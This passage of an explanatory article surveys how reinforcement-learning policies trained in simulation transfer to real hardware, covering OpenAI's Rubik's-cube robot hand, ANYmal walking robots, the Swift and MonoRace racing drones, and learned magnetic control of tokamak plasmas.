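Results varied widely even in the largest run, where four of the ten real trials reached the maximum of 50 and four others ended at 13 or fewer. With so few trials and such a wide spread, the averages from real trials are rough, and the difference between 13.3 and 16.0 could easily be due to chance.

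The 2018 policy fell from 18.8 to 4.0 even though the policy itself hadn't changed. The engineers had extended the rubber on the fingertips, moved cables inside the fingers and fitted better tendon parts, which made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. Akkaya and colleagues presume that such changes, along with those to the simulator, caused the drop. Retraining on the updated simulator with the old ranges didn't solve the problem, since the manual policy in the table was trained that way and still averaged only 2.7. Those ranges had suited the earlier hand and would have needed retuning for the new one. The time simulation saves can therefore be lost again if the hardware keeps changing.

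### A vision network that failed outside the simulator

A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. It trained only on rendered images, with randomized lighting, colours and camera positions. The team also trained a version without this variation:

| Training images | Orientation error in simulation | Orientation error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 3.95° | 128.83° |
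| Manual randomization | 6.52° | 7.81° |
| Automatic randomization | 15.76° | 7.48° |

The network trained without randomization was more accurate in simulation, but on real photographs it did no better than random guesses, which would be off by about 126 degrees on average. Automatic randomization gave the lowest error on real photographs and the highest in simulation, because the algorithm kept making the simulated images harder. Ranking the three networks by simulated error would have reversed their ranking by real error.

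### Solving the cube

Existing software computed which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves. Each move was either a quarter-turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The simulated cube consisted of 26 pieces, and the team rounded their edges because perfectly square ones jammed. They calibrated the cube's friction and other properties only roughly and left the rest to randomization.

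In the main test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to put it into a fixed scrambled state, which is as hard as solving it from that state. This required 43 moves (26 quarter-turns and 17 flips). Each policy had ten trials.

| Policy | Source of face angles | Average moves | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
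| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, largest run | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, largest run | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best success rate for a full solve was therefore two trials out of ten, and a third trial ended one move short. This somewhat understates the hand's ability, because no cube needs more than 26 quarter-turns and almost all need fewer. Long sequences can also fail often even when each move is reliable. If every move were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 moves would imply a success rate of about 96% per move, and a 90% chance would require about 99.8%.

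The sensors, which sat inside a modified commercial cube, measured the angle of each face to within about 5 degrees. When cameras tracked the cube instead, the same policy averaged fewer than half as many moves and never finished. The camera setup still relied on motion capture to track the fingertips, and the team had cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the cameras could tell how far a face had turned.

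Calibrating the simulated hand helped about as much. The engineers sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and recorded the joints' movements, which differed visibly. In a real finger, the two joints nearest the tip share a tendon, and one bends before the other, but the simulator bent both equally. The engineers added the missing tendon and pulleys, then adjusted the simulator's parameters until the movements matched. On a simplified cube with only two movable parts, this raised the average from 4.8 face turns to 14.3, again in ten trials each. Measurements of the real hand were therefore still needed despite wide randomization, but a modest amount of data, recorded without a cube in the hand, was enough for this improvement.

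The hand also kept turning the cube's faces when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when the researchers prodded the cube with a plush giraffe. None of these conditions appeared in training, but the team did not measure how much they reduced performance.

### What became of the project

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after its work on the cube. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the company attributed this to faster progress with other approaches. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said in Weights & Biases' podcast interview *What could make AI conscious?* that progress had been fastest where data was plentiful, and robotics didn't have enough. He had expected simulated practice and reinforcement learning to go very far, but had come to think that pretraining, in which a model first learns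 from a lot of existing data such as text, was about 100 times cheaper for the same gain in ability. He still believed in the hand team's approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company.

OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and had disbanded it again by November 2026 (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). By then, its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly for some tasks, and the company moved the researchers to the teams that build those models. OpenAI is still developing a humanoid robot and aims to demonstrate it in 2027.

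### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

Simulation remains the usual way to train a hand to turn objects, partly because people find such movements hard to demonstrate by teleoperation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands, 54 of which use reinforcement learning in simulation. In 23 of the 113, researchers first train a policy that receives exact information from the simulator, such as the object's position and friction, then train a second policy to imitate it using only what the real robot can sense.

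The newest work, however, has moved towards human demonstrations. In 2023, methods trained in simulation outnumbered those trained on demonstrations by 13 to 4. In 2025, 22 of 34 papers used demonstrations, as did 8 of the first 13 in 2026. Much of this work concerns grasping, tool use and two-handed tasks, which are part of a wider dispute over simulated training data. Abuelsamen also warns against comparing success rates between papers, because they define success differently and only 70 of the 113 report how many trials they ran.

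Automatic domain randomization is still in use. *DeXtreme* (2022) applied it to another robot hand, the Allegro, and its cube-turning task has become a benchmark. The best method in *EigenDEXplore* (2026) averaged 12.3 consecutive successful turns on this task, though in simulation. Language models can now do some of the engineers' work. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey, describes DrEureka, a system in which a language model chooses randomization ranges that work as well as human-designed ones. The same survey describes a hand that learned to spin more than ten pen-like objects by training in simulation and then on fewer than 50 real recordings.

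Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, simulated the touch sensing that OpenAI left out, as well as the forces in the joints. Their policies could hold an object with a specified grip force and turn it in a real five-fingered hand, with no further training on the robot.

The closest recent counterpart to OpenAI's cube work, *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), used real demonstrations instead of simulation. It trained a five-fingered hand on 435 successful quarter-turns that a person performed by teleoperation, about half an hour of recorded movement. The hand succeeded in 99% of 300 attempted turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes it was given, in about 137 seconds each. These were smaller cubes, with two pieces along each edge instead of three, and they had coded markers for the cameras. The robot could also put the cube down on a table to change its grip,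 whereas OpenAI's hand had to hold the cube throughout.

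## Walking robots and racing drones

Training in simulation has worked best for legged robots and racing drones. Their policies get almost all their practice in the simulator and often work on the real machine without further training. They also need far less practice than OpenAI's robot hand. A walking policy can learn from about a month of simulated time, while the hand needed 13,000 years for the Rubik's cube.

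A robot can also learn to walk without a simulator. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur by trial and error on the hardware. The robot needed only a modest number of trials, but they had to design an algorithm that learns from little data and needs little tuning for each task. Tuning an ordinary algorithm means repeating the training many times, which can break a legged robot.

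### A motor model from four minutes of data

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs 32 kg and is about the size of a medium dog. Its body is easy to simulate because the limbs are stiff and turn on good ball bearings, so the standard equations for rigid bodies describe them well. The motors are much harder to simulate because each of the 12 joints has an electric motor, a gearbox and a spring, and a command passes through several layers of control software before any force reaches the leg. An earlier model of these joints had nearly 100 parameters. The team spent more than a week tuning a model of this kind, without much success.

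They then trained a neural network to imitate the motors:

1. The real robot moved its feet up and down at varying heights and speeds, repeatedly touching the ground, while someone disturbed it by hand.
2. Sensors recorded three things at each joint 400 times a second: the difference between its commanded and actual position, its speed, and its torque (turning force).
3. The network learned to predict the torque from the position error and speed at that moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history helps it account for delays and for conditions inside the motor that the sensors can't measure.
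4. During training, the simulator used the network to calculate the torques and ordinary physics to calculate how the body moved.

Less than four minutes of recording produced over a million samples because all 12 joints supplied data at once. On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor, which delivers any commanded torque instantly. On the movements of the finished walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74.

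Whether the robot could walk depended on the motor model used in training. Policies trained with the ideal motor or the hand-tuned equations fell before completing one step, while the policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without falling. All the policies were otherwise trained the same way, with randomized masses and noisy sensor readings.

A desktop computer with one graphics processor simulated the nine days of training in four hours. The policy's average speed was off by 2.2% on the real robot and by 1.1% in simulation. A second policy, trained to run as fast as possible, reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, whose previous record was 1.2.

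A third policy learned to get up after a fall from 79 simulated days of training, which took 11 hours to compute. The real robot got up from all nine positions the team tried, including one almost upside down. The policy worked on its first attempt, but the team had to relax a limit on joint speed before it succeeded every time. They also needed the real robot to choose between network designs, because designs that performed similarly in simulation could perform very differently on hardware.

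### A teacher that knows the terrain

These policies walked on flat ground in a laboratory. Outdoors, snow, water and thick vegetation interfere with the cameras and laser scanners that a robot might use to map the ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained ANYmal to walk blind, using only its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures the body's rotation and acceleration. But a policy trained directly with reinforcement learning on only these sensors failed to learn to balance.

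They therefore trained in two stages, as researchers also do with robot hands. The first policy, the teacher, exists only in simulation. Reinforcement learning worked when this policy received the exact height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction under it and any force pushing the robot.

The second stage trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using only the real robot's sensors. The student receives up to two seconds of past readings. Training adjusts it to reduce

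(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's terrain summary − student's estimate)²

where the terrain summary is a set of numbers that the teacher's network computes from the exact information. The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation. The student therefore also gets training in the awkward positions that its own mistakes lead to.

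The student can estimate the terrain because the ground affects how the legs move. When a foot hits a step, it stops early, and the policy lifts it higher on the next stride, a reflex nobody programmed. When the real robot crossed a wet whiteboard, a separate network estimated the friction from the student's internal numbers, and its estimate dropped as soon as the first foot slipped. OpenAI's hand used its memory similarly. In simulated tests, students with two seconds of memory climbed higher steps than those with 0.02 seconds, and drifted 35.5% less far off course under a steady sideways push.

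The terrain also became harder as the policy improved. An algorithm searched for hills, steps and stairs on which the robot made good progress between 50% and 90% of the time, since the policy learns little from ground that is very easy or impossible to cross.

Training took about 12 hours for the teacher and 4 for the student on one desktop computer. The student then controlled two robots in an underground exploration competition held by DARPA, the US military research agency. It completed four one-hour missions without a fall or other failure of the walking controller.

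### Thousands of robots on one graphics processor

Most earlier systems simulated robots on ordinary processors and trained the policy on a graphics processor. Moving data between the two could take up to 50 times as long as the graphics processor's own calculations. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran both the simulation and the training on one graphics processor, which simulated 4,096 copies of the ANYmal robot at once.

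Each robot took 24 steps, or about half a second of movement, before the algorithm updated the policy with the experience of all 4,096. After 1,500 updates, each robot had moved for 12 minutes, and together they had about 34 days of experience. This took under 20 minutes of computing. Each robot therefore ran at roughly real-time speed, and training was fast because so many ran in parallel.

Adding more robots eventually stopped helping. If each update uses a fixed amount of data, adding robots shortens the stretch of movement collected from each one. When that stretch fell below about half a second, the algorithm could not reliably connect an action with its consequences, and performance dropped sharply.

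| Policy | Simulated experience | Computing time | Real data used in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, walking or running | 9 days | 4 hours | Under 4 minutes of motor recordings |
| Hwangbo and colleagues, getting up | 79 days | 11 hours | The same recordings |
| Lee and colleagues, blind walking | About 800 million steps for the teacher | 16 hours, including the student | Motor recordings from each type of robot |
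| Rudin and colleagues, rough ground | About 34 days | Under 20 minutes | Motor recordings and measured sensor noise |

Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for flat ground in less than four minutes of computing. Comparable policies that could sense rough terrain had taken 82 to 120 hours. Shorter training matters because engineers rarely get the reward right the first time. Some early policies dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so the team had to adjust the reward and retrain before they had a policy fit for the robot.

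The real robot climbed stairs and crossed obstacles without further training, but it was less reliable than in simulation. Unlike Lee and colleagues' student policy, this one used a map of the ground. The real robot built the map from laser scans, and the map was often wrong. The errors caused the most trouble at high speed, so the team limited the real robot to 0.6 metres per second.

### From four legs to two

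The same approach extends to two-legged robots, although they have fewer feet to recover their balance with. To get one such robot, Cassie, to walk, Rudin and colleagues had to add a reward for standing on one foot. They tested this only in simulation, but Aljalbout and colleagues count two-legged walking among the more recent successes of transfer to real robots.

It is less clear which parts of the method matter most for humanoids, because researchers have tested different techniques on different robots. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared them on a single humanoid, changing one factor at a time: randomized physics, random pushes, memory of past readings, simulated sensor noise and delay, the choice of sensor inputs and the size of the network.

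### Swift against the drone champions

Drone racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at over 100 km/h while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduces Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer.

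One part of Swift estimates the drone's position and motion from its camera and inertial sensor, using a neural network that finds the gates in the images. The policy, a small neural network, turns this estimate into a total thrust and a rate of rotation, the same commands that human pilots give. In simulation, the policy earned reward for approaching the next gate and for keeping it in the camera's view, which makes the position estimate more accurate.

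A policy trained only in the original simulator flew poorly with the drone's own sensors. The position estimate has errors that the simulator lacked, and the air pushes on a fast drone in ways that its equations missed. The team corrected both with residual models:

1. They trained a first policy in the original simulator.
2. They flew it around the real track. For these flights, the policy got its position from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone very accurately with external cameras, while the drone also recorded its own sensor data.
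3. They compared the drone's own position estimates with the motion-capture data to find the sensing errors, and its real motion with the simulated motion to find the errors in the physics.
4. They added models of both errors to the simulator and continued training the policy there.

The team used a different model for each kind of error. Sensing errors varied even in similar situations, so the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a range of likely errors, from which the simulator could draw a different one each time. Errors in the physics were largely repeatable, so the team used nearest-neighbour regression, which finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and applies a correction based on them.

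Other researchers have put the correction elsewhere. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a neural network that adds the forces and torques that a standard propeller model misses at high speed. They also describe methods that alter a simulator's input commands until the simulated motion matches the real robot's.

Kaufmann and colleagues needed only a small amount of flight data for the residual models, but the flights had to be on the race track because the errors depended on the surroundings, the track, the drone and its sensors. Beyond these flights, Swift flew many more laps on the real track. Its time-trial statistics, from a week of practice and racing, cover 483 laps, while those of the human pilots cover between 331 and 469.

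The races took place in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

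Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If it were only as good as the human pilots, it would still win at least that many about one time in five, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it was better. But Swift flew the fastest race, half a second faster than the best human time. It had some advantages besides its training. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and its inertial sensor measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.

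Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, two from being slower, and four from colliding with the opponent's drone. Swift couldn't detect the other drone, so it also flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead, whereas a human pilot could slow down and avoid risks.

### Racing outside the laboratory

Swift raced in a controlled space that its builders had already flown in. In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology pointed out that to race anywhere, a drone would also have to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly marked gates and other drones.

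His own group then won a 2025 international competition in Abu Dhabi, under less controlled conditions, with the drone system described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). The drone beat all the other autonomous teams and then three human world champions in a knockout tournament, reaching 100 km/h. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that this was the first time an autonomous drone had beaten a human pilot in an international competition.

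*荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026) reports that the organisers supplied both the drones and the track, so the team had to adapt to unfamiliar equipment. MonoRace used one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, without external motion tracking. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The system kept flying through camera interference and accelerations too strong for its inertial sensor to measure.

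In *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), another team at the Abu Dhabi championship reported top speeds of 43 km/h in the main autonomous event and 59 km/h in a drag race. This team planned its flight path with separate software. The comparison with MonoRace doesn't isolate the benefit of a learned policy, because the teams also used different methods to locate their drones.

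Members of the Delft group have also trained a policy, *SkyDreamer*, that maps pixels directly to motor commands (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025). Its world model learns to recover quantities available only during training, such as the drone's exact position, much as Lee and colleagues' student learns to estimate the terrain. During real flights, the model estimates the drone's position and physical parameters, so the same policy can fly different drones without retraining.

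### Why walking and flying transfer so well

Several features of these machines make the reality gap smaller or less harmful.

First, the engineers know the robot's body. They have the design files, can weigh the parts and can record how its motors behave. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in the limbs' mass properties because of cables and electronics, but modest randomization was enough to cover these. A robot hand that picks up a hammer or a cloth, by contrast, has to deal with an object that nobody has measured.

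The surroundings are also simple. A floor doesn't move away or change shape much when a robot steps on it, and a drone in flight touches only air. Each foot also touches the ground only briefly, for about 0.4 seconds at a time at the stepping rate Lee and colleagues used, so an error in simulating one contact has little time to grow before the foot lifts and the policy can place it again.

Feedback then corrects many of the remaining errors. Suppose an error in the simulator causes the real robot to drift an extra distance d from its intended course at every step, and a fraction k of the existing deviation remains after the policy corrects it. The deviation x changes according to

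x_next = k·x + d

and settles at d/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. If d is 1 cm and the policy removes half the deviation at each step, the robot ends up 2 cm off course. Without any correction, it would be a metre off after 100 steps. Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policy issued new commands 200 times a second, which gave it many chances to correct itself.

Finally, failure is easy to recognise. A simulator can end a rollout when the robot's body hits the ground or the drone hits a gate, and until then it can reward speed or progress along the track. Specifying exactly how the robot should move takes longer. Hwangbo and colleagues did all their reward tuning in simulation. They estimate about two days of it for walking, and spent about a week on getting up, mainly to stop the robot from swinging its legs dangerously or hitting its fragile parts.

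### Soft ground, wear and motors at their limits

Lee and colleagues' robot did not need a predictable floor to walk outdoors. It had trained only on rigid ground, yet it walked through mud, snow, moss, rubble and running water. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, 0.34 in mud and 0.25 in thick vegetation, compared with about 0.4 on a flat floor indoors. A conventional controller averaged only about 0.2 on moss and in mud, even with its falls excluded.

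The simulator didn't need to contain mud because it contained similar disturbances. Mud or a branch makes a leg move less than the policy expects, and so do the steps and pushes in training. In vegetation, the network that read the student's internal numbers detected a force against the direction of travel, and the robot pushed through. But this training works only for hazards the robot can feel and survive. Lee and colleagues note that their blind robot would walk off a cliff if told to.

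Hardware changes also seem to have done less harm than they did to OpenAI's hand. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies for more than three months on a heavily used robot, while the weight of its equipment changed by about 2 kg and one joint received a spring three times as stiff. They report that the policies continued to work well, but they did not measure whether performance declined. Walking may leave more room for error than turning a cube with the fingertips.

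Motor limits cause little trouble if the simulator includes them, since the policy can learn to work within them. Hwangbo and colleagues' running policy reached the motors' maximum torque and speed, yet the real robot was only about 5% slower than the simulated one. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a later policy that also used a motor's full torque to climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high. Limits that change are more dangerous. For example, the available torque falls with battery voltage, so a jump that needs full torque may work with a fresh battery and fail later in the day, because feedback can't correct an error if the motor has no torque left.

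Sensing has often been a bigger obstacle than the physics of the body. Poor terrain maps slowed Rudin and colleagues' robot, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed, because its gate detector depended on the track looking as it had in training. Swift had also never trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can carry on after one if the drone still flies.

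## Controlling fusion plasma with a controller trained in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into electrons and nuclei. Fusion on Earth requires temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. The coils have to keep the plasma away from the wall, because plasma that touches it loses heat and can damage the vessel. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better but are unstable. Once one starts drifting up or down, the drift accelerates, and the controller has only milliseconds to push it back.

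Real trials are even scarcer here than in robotics. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that experimental runs, called shots, last only one or two seconds on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Many research groups also share each machine. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* how they tested a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. They designed it to be able to take over partway through a shot so that they could use the end of other groups' experiments.

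A controller that loses the plasma can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse that may damage the machine. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could do irreversible damage inside ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. A policy that learned by trial and error on the real machine would lose the plasma repeatedly.

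### The simulator and the policy at TCV

Engineers normally calculate the coil currents for a shot in advance, then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's current, position and shape. During the shot, another program works out the shape from magnetic measurements. Much of this work has to be redone whenever physicists want a new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced this system with a single neural network trained in simulation.

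Their simulator, FGE, combines two sets of equations. Circuit equations describe the currents in the coils and the vessel. The Grad–Shafranov equation describes a plasma in which the magnetic force balances the pressure at every point:

J × B = ∇p

J is the electric current density in the plasma, B is the magnetic field and ∇p is the pressure gradient. Together, these equations predict how the plasma's shape and position respond to the coil voltages.

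FGE leaves out how heat and current spread through the plasma, so it can't predict the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure or how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. The team used domain randomization for these values, drawing them at random for each simulated shot from ranges based on earlier TCV experiments and hiding them from the policy. They also added to the simulation the sensor noise, delays and power-supply errors they had measured on the machine.

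The policy received 92 measurements of magnetic fields and coil currents, along with the target shape and plasma current. It set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Each decision had to take less than 50 microseconds, so the network was small and had no memory. During training, a larger network called the critic learned to predict future reward, which helped the algorithm improve the policy. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) reports that training worked only when the critic had memory. Degrave and colleagues also considered giving the policy memory, but warned that a policy with memory might specialise in the simulator's particular behaviour. OpenAI's robot hand, by contrast, depended on memory to adapt.

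The reward combined several objectives, each scored from 0 to 1 according to how close the plasma was to its target. A plain average would let the policy neglect a difficult objective and make up the points elsewhere. One alternative the team used was a weighted average that favours low scores:

reward = Σ w·x·e^(αx) / Σ w·e^(αx)

where x is an objective's score, w is its importance and α is a negative number. If α is −5 and two equally important objectives score 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is about 0.33, compared with a plain average of 0.6. The policy therefore gains most by improving whatever it does worst.

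Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. Unlike most robot simulators, FGE was far slower than the real system. Tracey and colleagues put the time needed to simulate one second at about five hours on a single processor core. At that speed, 5,000 copies would produce six or seven hours of simulated plasma a day, or more than 10,000 two-second shots, with no risk of damaging the vessel wall.

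### Early failures and the shapes achieved

The policy did not work immediately. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023), a set of slides on the project, shows one early shot lasting 0.024 seconds and a later one lasting 0.55 seconds. The team had to redesign the reward several times to get a stable plasma, and also had to upgrade the simulator. As with OpenAI's hand, the engineers learned from real trials while the policy trained only in simulation.

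Degrave and colleagues don't give the total number of real shots. In the experiments they report, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy, which had no further training on the machine. They considered a shape error of 2 cm acceptable in a vessel about 51 cm wide.

| Plasma | What the policy had to do | Typical shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | Stretch the plasma, move it 10 cm and shut it down safely | 0.75 cm |
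| Tall plasma | Hold a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER | Keep control while extra heating raised the pressure | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | Hold a D-shaped plasma facing the opposite way from usual | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | Bring two crossing points of the magnetic field from 34 cm to 6.6 cm apart | 0.65 cm |
| Droplets | Hold two separate plasmas at once for 0.2 seconds | Not reported |

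The tall plasma was so unstable that a small displacement would nearly triple in 0.7 milliseconds, enough time for the controller to act only seven times. The droplets were a new configuration for TCV. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have produced them too, but with much more design work. The team only had to change the simulated starting conditions and write a new reward.

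### Keeping the policy away from the simulator's weak spots

The team knew that FGE modelled some conditions badly, and they used a technique they called learned-region avoidance to keep the policy from exploiting them. If a simulated plasma entered one of these conditions, the policy lost reward, or the simulation stopped with a large penalty. The policy so learned to stay where the simulator was more accurate. The same technique enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

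The team also worked around a fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction, the supply can get stuck at zero if the controller requests too little voltage. The team penalised currents near zero instead of simulating this in detail. The policy learned to apply more voltage as the current changed direction, and the real coils didn't get stuck.

Engineers have to specify such limits because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, a learning algorithm maximises its reward without regard to limits that nobody wrote down. The result is sometimes harmless, as when Degrave and colleagues rewarded only the plasma's position and current, and the policy made the plasma rounder, which eliminated the vertical instability. But penalties can only keep a policy away from known errors.

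### More accurate in simulation than on the machine

Tracey and colleagues later tried to make the control more precise. They improved the training setup, and for one policy they also used a stricter reward for matching the target shape. They tested each policy in one shot on TCV:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Improved training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
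| Improved training and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but gave a slightly worse result on TCV. That difference is too small to mean much, especially since the method for reconstructing the plasma's edge is accurate only to about 1 cm, but there is no sign that the last improvement in simulation carried over to the machine. The error on TCV also grew during the shot. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the limit of the range used in training, and that the effects accumulated.

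For the snowflake configuration, a stricter reward cut the error in the positions of the crossing points from 3.46 cm to 0.27 cm in simulation, but only from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm on TCV. The real plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and the policy lost control of it 0.58 seconds after taking over. Tracey and colleagues concluded that the gap between simulation and hardware nearly outweighed any further gains they could make in simulation.

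An easy correction is to give the policy its average error so far as an input. If the simulator is slightly wrong, the real plasma current may settle a little below its target and stay there. A policy that receives only the latest measurements can't detect that the error has persisted, but one that receives the average can correct more strongly. In simulation, this greatly reduced the lasting error in the plasma current.

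### Learning instabilities from past shots

Some dangerous instabilities take too much computation to simulate from equations during training. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, forming islands that can grow until the plasma disrupts. Calculating when this will happen takes massive simulations that are far too slow for real-time control. Seo and colleagues instead trained a neural network on records of past DIII-D shots, labelled by whether the plasma was tearing. The network is in effect a small world model, trained on plasma measurements instead of the video used for world models in robotics.

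The network receives profiles of the plasma's density, temperature, rotation, pressure and magnetic structure, together with the proposed control settings. It predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later and the likelihood of tearing, T, from 0 to 1. The policy controls the total power of the heating beams and the plasma's triangularity (how D-shaped it is). Its reward is

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

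where β is the plasma pressure on a standard scale, about 2 in these experiments, and k is the risk the engineers will accept. The policy therefore tries to raise the pressure without letting the predicted risk reach k. Each training step began from a state recorded in a real shot, so prediction errors had no chance to build up over a long simulated one.

In a comparison shot with conventional control, tearing began at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. Policies trained with k = 0.5 and k = 0.7 each kept the plasma going until the planned end of the main phase. The most cautious policy, with k = 0.2, did not prevent a disruption. The model predicted an instability 300 milliseconds beforehand, but the policy could not reduce the beam power in response because the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set and that training had not included. Another shot disrupted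 after the machine lost control of the plasma current, which Seo and colleagues say was unrelated to the policy.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few shots, their work is a proof of concept. The plasma's survival is better evidence than the low tearing risk they report, because they estimated that risk with the same model they used to train the policy.

### Equations and past experience

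Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive of past shots but doubted that it was varied enough. Different coil voltages can produce the same shape, and the archive has few or no records of shapes nobody has tried. The force-balance equation, however, applies to any shape, so a policy could train on droplets in simulation before the machine had sustained them.

A model trained on data can capture effects that are too complex to calculate, but there is less reason to trust its predictions for plasmas unlike those in its training data. Seo and colleagues checked that their controlled shots stayed within the range of that data, which supports using the model on DIII-D under those conditions but not on a larger machine with a hotter plasma.

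Simulators based on physical equations also need experimental data. FGE could be used for new shapes, but its ranges for pressure and resistance came from earlier shots. Such ranges mattered in Subbotin and colleagues' experiments on DIII-D. Their simulator added heat transport, but their first policies trained in simulations without beam heating, so the plasma cooled during each run. On the real machine, stronger heating increased the policies' errors, and in one shot the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

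For the next policies, the researchers took measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor and held them fixed during each simulated run. This was less realistic, since real profiles change, but it covered a wider range of pressures. The new policies kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 cm of the target, and changes in heating had no visible effect on its position. Training took less than a day and used about 500,000 one-millisecond steps, or just over eight minutes of simulated plasma. The policies worked from the first shot without further tuning.

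The remaining errors resemble bias more than noise. In 11 shots with the same target, the height of the magnetic crossing point was usually off by about 4 cm, while its horizontal error was only about 0.4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulated and real plasmas, particularly in the current near the plasma's edge. More training in the same simulator would probably not correct the error.

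### Newer controllers and faster simulators

Learned control has since been tried on other machines. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) used a simulator reconstructed from real shots. In simulation, the policy was about as accurate as the conventional controller and used the coils less. A correction based on accumulated error helped with the remaining mismatch, and the team then ran the policy on the real tokamak. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) is more conservative, using neural networks to speed up a calculation within conventional shape control on MAST Upgrade in Britain.

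Simulators now also cover some of the physics that FGE omitted. TORAX (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024), developed at Google DeepMind, calculates how heat, particles and electric current move through the core of the plasma. It is fast. It is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the result. An optimiser can use this to improve a planned shot without trying every setting separately.

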